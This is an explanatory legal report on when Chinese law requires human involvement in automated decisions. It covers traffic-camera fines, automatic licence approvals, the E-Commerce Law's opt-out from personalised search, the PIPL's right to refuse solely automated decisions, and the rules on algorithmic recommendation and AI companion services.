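# Human review of automated administrative decisions in Chinese law

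## Automated decisions in Chinese administration and the laws that govern them

Automated administration (自动化行政) is administrative activity in which machines do some or all of the work that officials used to do. Chinese agencies use it to fine drivers, approve changes to licences and find people who qualify for benefits. No single statute specifies when an official must take part. The closest provisions are in three laws with different purposes. A much larger body of ministry rules, local documents and technical standards sits below these laws.

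### A fine and an approval

In off-site enforcement (非现场执法), cameras or sensors establish a violation with no officer at the scene. *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (Yu Lingyun 余凌云, 2021) describes how the traffic police use it, for example when a driver runs a red light. A sensor triggers a camera, which photographs the car, and the system stores the images. The Ministry of Public Security requires a person to check them before the record enters the violations database. The police must then notify the driver or the car's registered owner by app, text message or post within five days of that entry. The driver reads the alleged violation and proposed penalty on an app or self-service terminal and pays. The platform generates a penalty decision with a serial number and an electronic seal, usually without an officer's signature.

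Self-service is available only for warnings and fines of up to 200 yuan, which fall under the summary procedure, a shortened process for minor penalties. Heavier fines and the suspension or loss of a driving licence go through the ordinary procedure, where officers handle the case themselves. A driver who disputes the facts can stop partway through the self-service steps, and the case then goes back to officers.

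In 2021 the Xinbei district of Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, set up 14 kinds of automatic approval, including one for changes to the hygiene licence that public premises need. This approval is automatic from start to finish. The system reads the applicant's text and images, compares them with preset standards, issues a receipt and forwards the result to the department that supervises the premises, according to Liu Xing's (刘星) *行政裁量中的技术控制* (2022), a survey of how agencies computerise their discretion.

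### Partly and fully automated decisions

The two cases differ in whether anyone in the agency has to take part before the decision goes out. Shi Lidong (施立栋), in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (2022), a study of police software, uses this test to divide automated administration into two levels. In a partly automated decision, a machine does the preparation, but an official takes part before the agency issues the result. In a fully automated decision, no official takes part in the individual case. The Changzhou approval is fully automated. The camera fine is only barely on the partly automated side, because someone looked at the photograph but nobody in the police had to consider the fine itself. Yu expects better technology to make the photograph check unnecessary one day. The fine would then be fully automated, though the driver would notice no difference.

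The label has legal consequences, since the right to refuse in the Personal Information Protection Law covers only decisions made solely by automated means.

Partly automated decisions were by far more common than fully automated ones when Shi wrote, and Liu found that officials mostly made the final decision. In a system the Nanjing police introduced in 2017, for example, an officer enters the incident and ticks the relevant circumstances, the software calculates a penalty, and staff then review the result. Many Chinese scholars have concluded that partial automation needs no special safeguard because a human is already involved.

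Shi disagrees, citing a case from Zhuhai, a city in Guangdong. The local traffic regulation set a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for drivers who fail to clear their cars from the road after an accident. But the provincial police platform fixed the amount at 500 yuan, and Zhuhai's officers could issue penalties only through that platform, so every driver they fined paid the maximum. An official took part in each decision but could not change the amount, the one thing the regulation had left to official judgment. This is partly because local police often use software built at higher levels of government. One police branch in Shenzhen counted 70 systems that its front-line officers used daily, and it had built only 10 of them itself. The rest came from the city, the province or the ministry. Lower-level officers can enter data in such systems but cannot change the settings.

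### How widely agencies use automation

Wang Xixin, a professor at Peking University, reports in *China* (2026), a country chapter in the Italian Journal of Public Law, that it is very hard to say what share of Chinese administrative work machines now do, because no systematic and comprehensive empirical research exists. Wang still considers the effect on Chinese administration broad and deep. The available evidence consists of local examples and some official figures that measure related things rather than this share.

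Liu groups the examples into four fields. In 2016 the Sichuan city of Bazhong pioneered automation in penalties with a police system that calculates sanctions. By 2021 the tax authority in Liaoning province had built its penalty scales into its tax software, which calculates routine fines for filing, invoice and registration offences. In approvals, the Guangxi region formally introduced automatic processing in 2017, and Shanghai's Hongkou district followed in 2020 with a service for certain retail licences that it advertised as free of human intervention. Universities have used data on students to find those in need and pay them support discreetly, so that they no longer have to apply in public.

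The fourth field is rating, and its main example is the health code used during the Covid-19 years. Software gave each resident a red, yellow or green code, which determined where that person could go. In 2022 local authorities in Henan province gave red codes to people planning to protest over a banking fraud. Wang calls this the most notable case of public accountability in this area, and it ended with the demotion of a few low-ranking officials. The fault lay with the people who intervened in the system, which shows that human involvement does not always protect those affected.

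The best figures are for traffic cameras. By the end of February 2026, Shanghai's traffic police headquarters had equipped 5,455 sites, and its devices could detect 33 kinds of violation, according to an evaluation for the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau (上海市财政局), *财政项目支出绩效评价报告* (2026). The processing rate for the violations they caught was 84.48 per cent. The national online platform for traffic business, known as 12123, had 490 million users by 2023, according to the China Road Traffic Safety Association (中国道路交通安全协会, 2023). Yu lists shipping, market supervision, environmental protection and hazardous chemicals among the fields that have borrowed the method from traffic enforcement. *上海市城市管理领域非现场执法工作规定* (2023), issued by Shanghai's urban management bureau (上海市城市管理行政执法局), allows its use against street trading, uncovered lorries and night-time building work.

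Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局) reported for 2025 that applicants could complete all 560 of its services online, and that it had handled about 1.74 million cases. These figures don't show how many cases a machine decided, because an official may still handle an application submitted online. Large AI models are a newer element. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院), in *数字政府建设发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025), cites guidance on how government bodies should deploy them.

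### The order of legal sources

Chinese rules on human involvement appear at every level of the legal system, from national statutes to equipment standards, and the level determines how firmly a duty binds an agency. The top three rows below follow the ranking in the Legislation Law, a statute that has semi-constitutional status according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). The bottom two rows are outside that ranking.

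| Source | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Administrative Penalty Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council (the central government) | Regulation on Optimising the Business Environment |
| Ministry rule | A ministry or similar central body | The Ministry of Public Security's rule on handling traffic violations |
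| Normative document | Agencies at any level | Shanghai's 2023 provisions on off-site enforcement in urban management |
| Recommended standard | A ministry or standards body | GA/T 1043-2013, on maintaining traffic monitoring equipment |

Local people's congresses pass local regulations, which rank below the State Council's regulations. Local governments issue rules, which have the same authority as ministry rules.

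Under Article 91 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in the English text published by China Daily, a ministry's rule may reduce citizens' rights or add to their obligations only if it has a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, the ministry also may not expand its own powers or reduce its statutory duties. So if a law requires an official to check something, the ministry cannot release its staff from that duty by rule. If it tries, the State Council can change or annul the rule. The Standing Committee can likewise annul State Council regulations that contravene a law.

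Normative documents are the circulars, opinions and working provisions that agencies issue in large numbers. The Legislation Law mentions them once, in Article 116, which obliges the issuing bodies to keep them in order. In daily work they often matter more than higher-ranking law, because they are the rules local offices follow. Recommended standards have even less legal force. Yu read court judgments on camera fines and found that judges treat the technical standard for camera evidence as a recommendation. Courts upheld fines even when the record had too few images or lacked the device's number, if the evidence as a whole proved the violation.

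The requirement that a person check camera records has moved from lower-level rules into statute. Article 114 of the Road Traffic Safety Law of 2003 gave the police a basis for camera fines, and related norms, most of them ministry rules and normative documents, required a person to check each record before it entered the system. These norms bound only the traffic police. In 2021 the legislature added their core requirements to the Administrative Penalty Law, which made the check a duty for every agency that imposes penalties based on surveillance equipment. Lower-level documents then had to conform. Shanghai's urban management bureau had been working under trial provisions since October 2020, and its drafting note (*起草说明*) gives the new statutory article as the reason for replacing them.

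Software can override a law in practice, even though it has no legal rank. The Road Traffic Safety Law requires the police to issue an inspection certificate to any vehicle that meets the safety standards, and forbids extra conditions. But the ministry's computer system would not print the certificate until the owner had cleared all outstanding traffic violations. The Supreme People's Court said in a 2007 reply that unresolved violations were no ground for refusal, and local police forces repeatedly lost in court. By Shi's account, they reported the problem to the ministry without result, and in some cases could not carry out the judgments against them because the system would still not print the certificate.

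### Three statutes, and no general law

The three main statutes on this subject are all laws in the strict sense, so none outranks the others, but they address different parties.

The E-Commerce Law, adopted by the Standing Committee in August 2018 and effective from 1 January 2019, regulates businesses that sell goods or services online. Its purpose is to keep the market orderly and protect those who trade in it. The relevant provision lets consumers opt out of search results based on their personal characteristics.

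China adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in August 2021, and it took effect that November. The law regulates handlers of personal information, meaning any organisation or individual that decides why and how to process it, in order to protect the people the information is about. It gives them the right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means when that decision significantly affects their rights and interests.

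The older Administrative Penalty Law dates from 1996 and is meant to control how agencies punish. Article 41, added by a January 2021 revision that took effect on 15 July that year, bars agencies from using a surveillance record as evidence unless someone has reviewed it. The law is the only one of the three that deals specifically with government agencies' use of machines, but it covers only penalties, so Article 41 does not apply to an approval like the one in Changzhou.

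Wang finds that no Chinese statute defines "automated administrative decisions", which remains an academic term, and that neither the constitution nor any statute generally authorises agencies to make them. No law expressly forbids them either. The general view, he reports, is that agencies may partly automate their decisions, and they already do.

Contrary to his account, the PIPL does define "automated decision-making". Article 73 describes it as the use of computer programs to analyse or assess such things as a person's habits, finances, health or credit and to make decisions on that basis. This definition is for data protection and does not affect his main finding. His claim that no citizen has ever sued the government over automated administrative decision-making can be true only on a narrow reading of the term, given the many judgments on camera fines and police software that Yu and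 Shi cite.

### Where a person can enter

"Human review" can mean different things depending on when it happens. Shi counts any arrangement that keeps automated equipment under control as human intervention, whether it operates before, during or after the decision. A person can intervene in an administrative decision at five points.

1. Vetting the equipment. Before a device goes into use, someone confirms that its installation is lawful and that it works properly. In Shanghai the city's traffic police headquarters must approve the districts' cameras before the districts switch them on.
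2. Checking the record. Someone looks at what the device captured in the individual case, for instance whether the number plate is legible and the photograph shows the violation.
3. Taking the decision. An official considers the facts and the law and settles the outcome, perhaps with a machine's proposal on the screen.
4. Stepping in on request. The person affected objects or refuses, and an official takes over from the machine.
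5. Reviewing afterwards. A higher administrative body, in the procedure called administrative reconsideration (行政复议), or a court examines a decision that already exists.

Human review at one of these points cannot replace review at another. Vetting can reveal a badly calibrated radar but not a single misread plate. Checking the record can catch the misread plate, but some errors do not appear in the record. In a 2018 Shanghai case, the police system marked Lu Yafang's car as due for compulsory scrapping because it had missed its inspections for three consecutive periods. The data were accurate, but the car had missed the inspections because somebody was unlawfully holding it in a private dispute. Only a person who made the decision or listened to the owner could have taken that into account.

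Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law applies mainly at the first two points, and the PIPL's right to refuse applies at the fourth. The E-Commerce Law's opt-out applies at none of them, because it changes the results a consumer sees without involving a human.

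## Opt-outs from personalised results in the E-Commerce Law and the platform rules

Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law requires a business that tailors search results to a consumer's interests, buying habits or other characteristics to offer, at the same time, options that do not target those characteristics. The business must also "respect and equally protect" consumers' lawful rights and interests, as China Daily's English text puts it (*Electronic Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2018).

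### Who owes the duty, and when

The duty falls on e-commerce operators, which Article 9 defines as people and organisations whose business is selling goods or providing services over the internet or another information network. They include platforms, the merchants who trade on them and sellers with their own websites. A small shop that personalises the search results on its own site therefore owes the same duty as a large platform.

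The duty applies only to search results. A shopper who types "running shoes" into a search box can demand a neutral option, but the wording does not clearly cover suggestions that she scrolls through on the home page without searching. For advertisements, Article 18 only refers operators to the Advertisement Law. The E-Commerce Law also excludes financial products and content services such as news and video programmes, so it does not cover a video app's feed.

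Operators may continue to personalise results without asking shoppers first, but they must also offer the neutral option alongside them. Article 18 does not specify which a shopper sees by default.

Under Article 77, the market regulator orders the operator to correct the breach within a set time and confiscates any illegal gains. It may add a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or 200,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. The breach also goes into the operator's public credit record under Article 86, according to the same China Daily text.

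These sums are small for a large platform. The maximum fine under Article 77, 500,000 yuan, is 0.0005 per cent of revenue for a platform that takes in 100 billion yuan a year. *电子商务法迎修改 明确平台经济各方权利义务* (2026), a report by the Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), describes a view in the industry that even the law's highest fine, 2 million yuan, is now too low for serious violations by platforms of that size.

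### A shopper who opts out

Suppose a shopper searches a large platform for running shoes. She has bought expensive pairs before, so the software predicts that she will want a 900-yuan pair and puts it first. A 300-yuan pair with twenty times the sales is further down. She switches personalisation off and searches again. The platform now sorts by sales, and the cheaper pair comes first.

The second ranking is also automatic, and no employee looks at her search at any stage. Article 40 of the E-Commerce Law requires platforms to display search results in various ways, according to factors such as price, sales volume and the seller's credit standing, and a program can do all of this sorting. Paid placements can stay near the top if the platform labels them as advertisements.

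Once she opts out, her purchase history no longer affects the order of the shoes, though Article 18 does not require the platform to delete that history. She benefits from being able to compare the two lists and see what the platform had been choosing for her. But if the merchant with the cheaper pair has inflated its sales with fake orders, which Article 17 forbids, the neutral ranking will be wrong too. The opt-out does not give her anyone who can look into it.

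Article 18 also does not cover prices. If the platform charges her more than other customers for the same shoes, she can rely instead on the PIPL, which since 2021 has prohibited unreasonable differences in price and other trading conditions in automated decisions.

### From search results to marketing and feeds

The opt-out also appears in two later instruments, Article 24(2) of the PIPL and a set of provisions on algorithmic recommendation, and each extends it to activities that Article 18 does not cover. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the provisions with three other central bodies. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022 and have the rank of a ministry rule.

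| Provision | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What they must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Law, Article 18 | E-commerce operators | Search results tailored to a consumer | An option that does not target personal characteristics |
| PIPL, Article 24(2) | Handlers of personal information | Pushing information or marketing to individuals by automated decision-making | The same kind of option, or an easy way to refuse |
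| 2022 provisions, Article 17 | Providers of algorithmic recommendation services | Providing such a service | The same kind of option, or a convenient way to switch the service off |

The E-Commerce Law, the PIPL and the 2022 provisions all use the same Chinese phrase for the neutral option, 不针对其个人特征的选项 ("an option that does not target their personal characteristics"), though English translations vary. The PIPL applies it to suggestions and promotions shown to people who have not searched for anything. The 2022 provisions also apply it to news and video feeds.

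China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) says the PIPL rule aims to break the "information cocoons" that personalised recommendations create. It also says the PIPL regulated this technology for the first time. The PIPL did introduce the legal term "automated decision-making", but Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law had regulated personalised search results since 2019.

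Because of the word "or" in the two later provisions, a shop that sends out personalised offers can comply with Article 24(2) by letting people unsubscribe. They then receive no offers, and the shop never has to produce a neutral version. This makes sense for marketing, which people can do without, but it would not work for search, because someone looking for shoes still needs a list of shoes.

Article 17 of the 2022 provisions is the most detailed of the three. If a user switches the recommendation service off, the provider must stop it immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the provider uses to target them, such as one marking someone as a runner. *算法推荐终于可关闭，中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary on the provisions as they took effect, describes the off switch as a world first and discusses the difficulties of putting it into practice.

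The provisions define algorithmic recommendation broadly enough to include ranking and search filtering as well as personalised suggestions. If that definition is read literally, switching off algorithmic recommendation would leave an app with almost no way to order its content. A provider can avoid this problem by choosing the other alternative in Article 17 and offering a feed that an algorithm still orders, but without using personal characteristics.

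### Manual intervention and complaints

Article 11 of the 2022 provisions requires providers to "establish and perfect mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice" (English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Translation*). Out of context, this could be mistaken for a right to have a person review what the algorithm has done.

The rest of Article 11 concerns front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows, where providers must actively present information that conforms to "mainstream value orientations". The purpose of staff intervention is therefore to control what the public sees. A user who believes an algorithm has treated her unfairly cannot use Article 11 to obtain a review of her case.

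Article 22, on complaints, is closer to what she needs. Providers must set up convenient channels for complaints, publish how they handle them and how long an answer takes, and report the outcome. A complaint may well reach an employee, but the article does not require this, so a provider could answer with software and still meet the literal terms. The article also does not require that whoever handles the complaint be able to change the algorithm's result.

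Article 17 also requires providers to give an explanation and bear liability under the law when their algorithms have a major influence on users' rights and interests. The PIPL includes a similar right to an explanation, along with the right to refuse a solely automated decision, but the 2022 provisions do not repeat the right to refuse.

Delivery riders and other platform workers are in a similar position. Article 20 requires a platform that dispatches work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to establish and improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay and set working time. It does not require a manager to check an individual rider's pay when the software has calculated it wrongly.

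The sanctions do little to strengthen these duties. Under Article 31, as translated by Toner and colleagues, authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach, unless a higher law provides otherwise. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities order it to suspend information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These sanctions apply to the duties on the off switch and the complaint channels. For the manual intervention duty in Article 11, the provisions refer to other laws and rules and set no fine of their own.

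### Human takeover in AI companion services

Rules on human-like AI services came closer to requiring human involvement in individual cases. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures for services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as AI companions. Under Article 11 of the draft, if a user explicitly stated that they intended to kill or harm themselves, a human had to take over the conversation (由人工接管对话) and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers' safety assessments also had to cover how these takeovers worked.

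The final measures, which five central bodies issued on 10 April 2026, omit the takeover duty. They took effect on 15 July, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Under Article 13, a provider that detects extreme emotions must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

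Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* counts the removal among several changes that relaxed rigid operational requirements, and describes the approach as more pragmatic. The change matters a good deal for human review because a provider can generate calming text by machine, and Article 13 does not rule out an automatic message to the emergency contact. The only person the article clearly involves is therefore a relative or friend, who has no control over the service. Article 9 requires providers to have content-management staff suited to the size and type of the service, but it does not require any of them to join a particular conversation.

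The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, still regard Article 13 as a significant step. In their reading, regulators no longer treat such AI as a tool that passively produces content, and now expect at least minimal risk detection and response. This is compatible with the loss of the takeover rule, because the final measures require a response but let the provider decide whether a person or a machine gives it.

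The final version dropped the draft's fixed procedure but made the penalties stricter. The draft provided for warnings, correction orders and suspension of the service, with no fine of its own. The final version, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese in full, adds fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers that refuse to correct a breach or commit a serious one. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the breach has harmed someone's life or health.

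The measures also require a provider that identifies a user as a minor to switch the service to a restricted mode or take other prescribed steps, and to offer a channel for appeal. This appeal resembles a challenge to an automated decision, because an adult whom the software has misjudged can use it to contest the classification. Here too, the text does not require a person to decide the appeal.

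All of this applies only to services with continuous emotional interaction. The final measures exclude customer service, question-answering and work assistants that do not involve it, so an ordinary chatbot that explains how to apply for a licence would not be covered, whoever runs it.

### The 2026 draft amendment

The E-Commerce Law is under revision. On 4 July 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Ministry of Commerce began consulting on a draft amendment with 20 provisions (Xinhua, *China seeks public feedback on draft amendment to e-commerce law*, 2026). The consultation ran until 4 August (Global Times, *China solicits public opinion on amendments to e-commerce law*, 2026). The two bodies planned to revise the draft based on the comments.

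The draft amendment leaves Articles 18 and 77 unchanged, so the opt-out would keep its present scope and the maximum fine for violating it would stay at 500,000 yuan. None of the draft's provisions mentions algorithms, although Xinhua notes that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for stronger oversight of platforms' data and algorithms.

The draft could still affect how the opt-out in Article 18 is enforced. It introduces a fine for platforms of up to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover where the circumstances and consequences are especially serious. It names four articles whose breach can lead to this fine, which cover checking merchants' identities, dealing with unlawful goods, unreasonable restrictions on merchants and consumer protection. Article 18 is not among them, but the list ends with "etc." (等). A regulator could therefore argue that the fine extends to other duties, though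 a breach of the opt-out would be an unlikely first case for that argument.

A second change, which is more likely to matter, would let regulators summon a platform for talks, open a special investigation or issue a warning letter whenever it neglects its legal duties in a way that disrupts or might disrupt the online market. This wording is broad enough to include a missing or hidden opt-out. The change would give regulators more ways to make platforms provide the opt-out, but would not alter what the opt-out does.

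### The link to the right to refuse, and the limit at public power

The argument that Article 18 is an ancestor of the PIPL's right to refuse rests on the text. Article 24(2) of the PIPL reuses Article 18's phrase about personal characteristics, and the right to refuse follows in Article 24(3). Both Article 18 and the right to refuse also allow a business to use an automated system and let the person affected decide whether to object.

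Article 24(2) clearly descends from Article 18 of the 2018 E-Commerce Law, but the right to refuse has a much weaker link to it. Article 18 lets shoppers object to the use of their profiles in any personalised search result, however trivial, and a platform can comply by showing a different automatic result. The right to refuse depends on how seriously a decision affects someone. It lets them object to a machine deciding alone, an idea that is new compared with the 2018 law.

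Article 18 does not apply to an agency exercising public power, because the E-Commerce Law covers only business activities. Police who fine a driver, for example, are not selling anything, and the driver is not their consumer. Agencies appear in the law mainly as regulators, and an agency punishes breaches of Article 18. Because coverage depends on the activity, a state-owned company that sells goods online would have the same duty as any other seller.

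Extending the opt-out to agencies would achieve little. A camera fine depends on where the car was and what colour the light was, so a driver who could demand a decision that ignored his interests and habits would receive the same fine.

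## The right to refuse a solely automated decision under the Personal Information Protection Law

Article 24(3) of the PIPL gives people two rights when a handler of personal information uses automated decision-making to reach a decision that significantly affects their rights and interests (official text, 2021, printed in the Standing Committee's gazette). They can require the handler to explain, and they can refuse to let it decide solely by automated means. The rest of Article 24 also applies to minor decisions. Its first paragraph requires transparent decisions and fair results and bans unreasonable price differences, and its second lets people opt out of personalised marketing.

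*Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang Menglu, 2024) lists finance among the industries that algorithms influence most. A refused loan is a test case for every part of the sentence. Suppose a woman named Li uses her phone to apply for a bank loan of 30,000 yuan. A program weighs her credit history, payment records and income, and refuses her within seconds. She may have good reason to want a person to review her case. Wang Menglu points out that such models judge people mainly by attributes they share with others in the same risk category, and may misjudge those who do little online.

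### What the law means by automated decision-making

The definition in Article 73 requires a program to automatically analyse or assess something about a person, such as their credit, and a decision to follow. Li's refusal meets both requirements. If the program had merely returned her form because she had left out her phone number, that probably would not have met the definition, since the program would have checked the form without assessing her.

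Some commentary, such as Wang Xixin's chapter, overlooks this definition. *聚光灯下的新篇章* (Duan Zhichao and colleagues, 2021), a note from the law firm Han Kun, quoted it the day after the law's adoption and gave credit checks, job applicant screening and staff appraisals as common examples.

The definition leaves open whether the program must also make the decision. In the Chinese wording, "automatically" (自动) modifies the analysis and assessment, and the decision comes afterwards. A loan officer who reads a computed score and then decides could therefore still be engaged in automated decision-making. This reading explains why Article 24(3) needs the word "solely" (仅), which would add nothing if automated decision-making always excluded people.

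Duan and colleagues interpret the two rights in a compatible way, calling the right to an explanation "absolute" and the right to refuse "relative" because only the right to refuse depends on the absence of human intervention. If an officer decides Li's case with the score on the screen, Li cannot refuse the decision but can still ask for an explanation.

Li also needs to know which company to ask, which is less obvious if a platform scores her and a bank lends the money. If the two companies jointly decide why and how to use her data, Article 20 lets her exercise her rights against either of them. If the platform only processes data on the bank's behalf, the bank is the handler and must respond to her request.

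### Whether a clerk's click is enough

The PIPL does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The more convincing test is whether the person could have changed the result. A literal reading might require only that somebody take part, and the bank could then defeat the right by hiring a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The case of the Zhuhai police officers whose software allowed only the maximum fine shows that a person can take part in a decision without having any influence on it.

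A clerk who sees only Li's name and the word "refused" adds nothing to the decision, and neither does one who can read her whole file but cannot enter an approval in the software. It is harder to judge a clerk who can approve the loan but follows the score in 99 cases out of 100. The score may be very good, or the clerk may not be reading the files. The time spent on each file would help distinguish the two, but the bank holds those records, and Article 24 does not state who must prove that a person was really involved.

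European regulators and courts have gone further on this question, though Chinese courts do not have to follow them. In Britain, draft guidance from the data protection regulator (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks meaningful human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it draws strongly on it. Wu Yuyang 吳雨陽 (2024), a Chinese summary of that ruling, concludes that any company providing important automated support for decisions may now be covered. Under that approach, Li could challenge the score itself if the clerk relied heavily on it, but probably not if the clerk weighed her application independently.

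### Who decides whether the impact is significant

Article 24(3) applies only if the decision has a significant impact, and Li's own belief that it does is not enough. The bank judges the impact first, when Li sends her request. If it rejects the request, Article 50 requires it to give reasons. She can then complain to a regulator or sue, so a court may make the final decision.

Wang Menglu criticises the law for giving no criteria for a "significant impact". The bank could argue that nobody has a right to a loan, so a refusal takes nothing from Li. But the article protects interests as well as rights, and Duan and colleagues, drawing on European practice, count the refusal of a transaction or a job as significant. China's National Financial Regulatory Administration (2026) also treats lending decisions as serious, classing the use of generative AI in credit approval as high-risk in its guiding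 opinions on AI in banking and insurance (*关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见*). A court would therefore have good grounds to find that refusing a 30,000-yuan loan has a significant impact. It would be less likely to find one if the bank had cut a 5,000-yuan credit limit to 4,500.

Li could also make a weak argument from Article 55, which requires an impact assessment for several listed activities, including automated decision-making, and for "other" activities that significantly affect people's rights and interests. The word "other" suggests that the legislature considered automated decision-making significant in itself. But if every automated decision were significant, the condition in Article 24(3) would have no purpose.

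### What the bank has to explain

Li may not know that the bank's decision to reject her was automated. Article 17 requires the bank to tell her in advance how it will process her data and how she can exercise her rights, but it does not require the bank to say, when it rejects her, whether a person took part in the decision. If she asks for an explanation, she may learn whether the decision was solely automated and so whether she can refuse it.

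The law does not specify what an explanation must contain. Duan and colleagues list possible subjects, including the model's basic principles, its data, its fairness and who is responsible for it. They also find it unclear how the right to an explanation relates to Article 48, which lets people ask a handler to explain its rules for processing personal information. An explanation of the bank's general rules would be the same for every applicant, but Article 24(3) concerns a particular decision, so Li can reasonably expect to hear why the bank refused her.

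Wang Menglu warns that if a lender disclosed its whole credit model, competitors could copy it and applicants could manipulate what they submit. Most borrowers would also not understand the technical details. These are good reasons not to publish source code, but they don't justify refusing to tell Li that two late payments in March lowered her score. If one of those payments was on time, she can request a correction under Article 46, and the bank has to check the record.

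In a similar German case, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company almost €500,000 in 2025. The company's algorithms had rejected, without human oversight, credit card applications from people with good credit, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties.

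### What happens after she refuses

Article 24(3) does not specify what the bank must do once Li objects. The bank could have an employee consider her application from scratch, have an employee look over the machine's result and confirm it, or close the file without deciding anything.

The last possibility shows the main weakness of the right for someone seeking a benefit. If a program had frozen Li's account, a successful objection could lift the freeze. But cancelling the refusal of a loan still leaves her without one, so she gains only if someone then has to decide again. Article 16 stops a handler from withholding a service because a customer will not consent to data processing, unless the data is necessary for the service. But Li does not object to the bank using her data, and only wants a person to make the decision.

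The most important omission is therefore an explicit right to human intervention. As Wang Menglu notes, Article 24 also does not give Li a right to present her case or contest the result. The article sets no standard for reviewers, who Wang Menglu thinks should have both the ability and the authority to change the decision. Without such a rule, the bank could give Li's objection to a junior employee who sees only the score and has no power to approve loans.

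Article 24(3) sets no deadline for responding to a person who refuses a solely automated decision. It doesn't even require a "prompt" (及时) response, as the PIPL does when people ask to see or correct their data. Article 50 requires a convenient procedure for requests but doesn't specify a number of days. A borrower who needs money for rent this week could therefore challenge a decision successfully and still receive the new one too late.

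The article also lists no exceptions, so the bank cannot answer Li's objection by arguing that she consented or that the decision was needed to conclude a contract. But the article does not specify what the bank must do next, and how much the lack of exceptions helps her depends on that.

### The comparison with European law

Chinese commentators usually compare Article 24(3) with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a similar purpose but differs in several details.

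| Question | PIPL, Article 24(3) | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What effect must the decision have? | A significant impact on rights and interests | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones |
| Are there exceptions? | None stated | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent |
| Can the person demand human intervention? | Not stated | Yes, where the contract or consent exception applies |
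| Can the person give their view and contest the decision? | Not stated | Yes, in the same cases |

The GDPR's preamble names the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the European right would clearly cover Li's case. If a European lender could show that it needed automated decisions to conclude loan contracts, its software could refuse her, but she could then have a person intervene. The Chinese right looks stronger because it has no exceptions, but it doesn't guarantee Li human intervention. A European applicant therefore has a clearer way of reaching a person.

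English-language summaries can hide these differences. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), a handbook for companies, uses the GDPR's wording to describe the Chinese rule, calling it a right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing. The PIPL grants a right to refuse (有权拒绝), and the difference affects whether the bank may use its program before Li objects.

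### A prohibition, or a right that someone must invoke

Article 24(3) could mean that a bank must involve a person in every significant decision from the start, or that it may let its program decide until a customer objects. If a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a month and 50 of them object, the first reading requires it to involve a person in all 10,000 of those decisions, and the second in only 50.

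Wang Menglu interprets the right to refuse as close to a prohibition. Since the PIPL has no exceptions, Wang reasons, handlers cannot use consent, contractual need or legal authorisation to justify a solely automated decision with a significant impact. This may place a heavy burden on companies. This reading goes further than the text. Article 24(3) gives individuals the power to refuse such a decision but does not forbid handlers from making one, so a bank would not need an exception to let its program decide.

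Wang Yuan 王苑 (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, defends the view that the right applies only when a person invokes it. On this account, EU law generally prohibits solely automated decisions and makes companies responsible for involving a human, whereas Chinese law lets individuals bring a human into the process indirectly, by demanding it. Companies therefore do not have to staff every decision, a requirement that could unreasonably hold back the AI industry.

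The wording of Article 24 supports Wang Yuan's reading. The legislature used "must not" (不得) to ban unfair prices outright in the article's first paragraph, but wrote in the third that the individual "has the right". The practical objection to this reading is that people who do not know a program has judged them will not use the right, and those who most need a loan may be the least willing to argue with the lender. This is a good reason to change the law, but the current text does not ban solely automated decisions.

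Wang Yuan's contrast with Europe is less secure. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler 2022) shows that European scholars also disagree about whether their own provision is a prohibition or a right, so the GDPR can't settle the Chinese dispute. In *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用*, Weng Mingjie 翁明杰 (2025) rejects both readings for decisions by government agencies and proposes a more flexible, less confrontational compromise. Weng also calls the construction of the Chinese provision relatively crude.

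Wang Yuan argues that people can invoke the right before, during or after the decision. The law's wording allows this reading because it lets the individual refuse the act of deciding by machine as well as a finished result. Li could then ask for a loan officer when she applies, before there is any rejection to cancel. The bank would still have to agree that the coming decision was significant.

### Duties that apply before anyone objects

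Other parts of the PIPL require a bank to act even if no customer complains. Under Article 55, it must assess the impact on personal information before using it for automated decision-making, even if the effects are minor. The assessment must consider whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, what risks people face, and whether the safeguards are effective and match those risks. Under Article 56, the bank must keep the report for at least three years.

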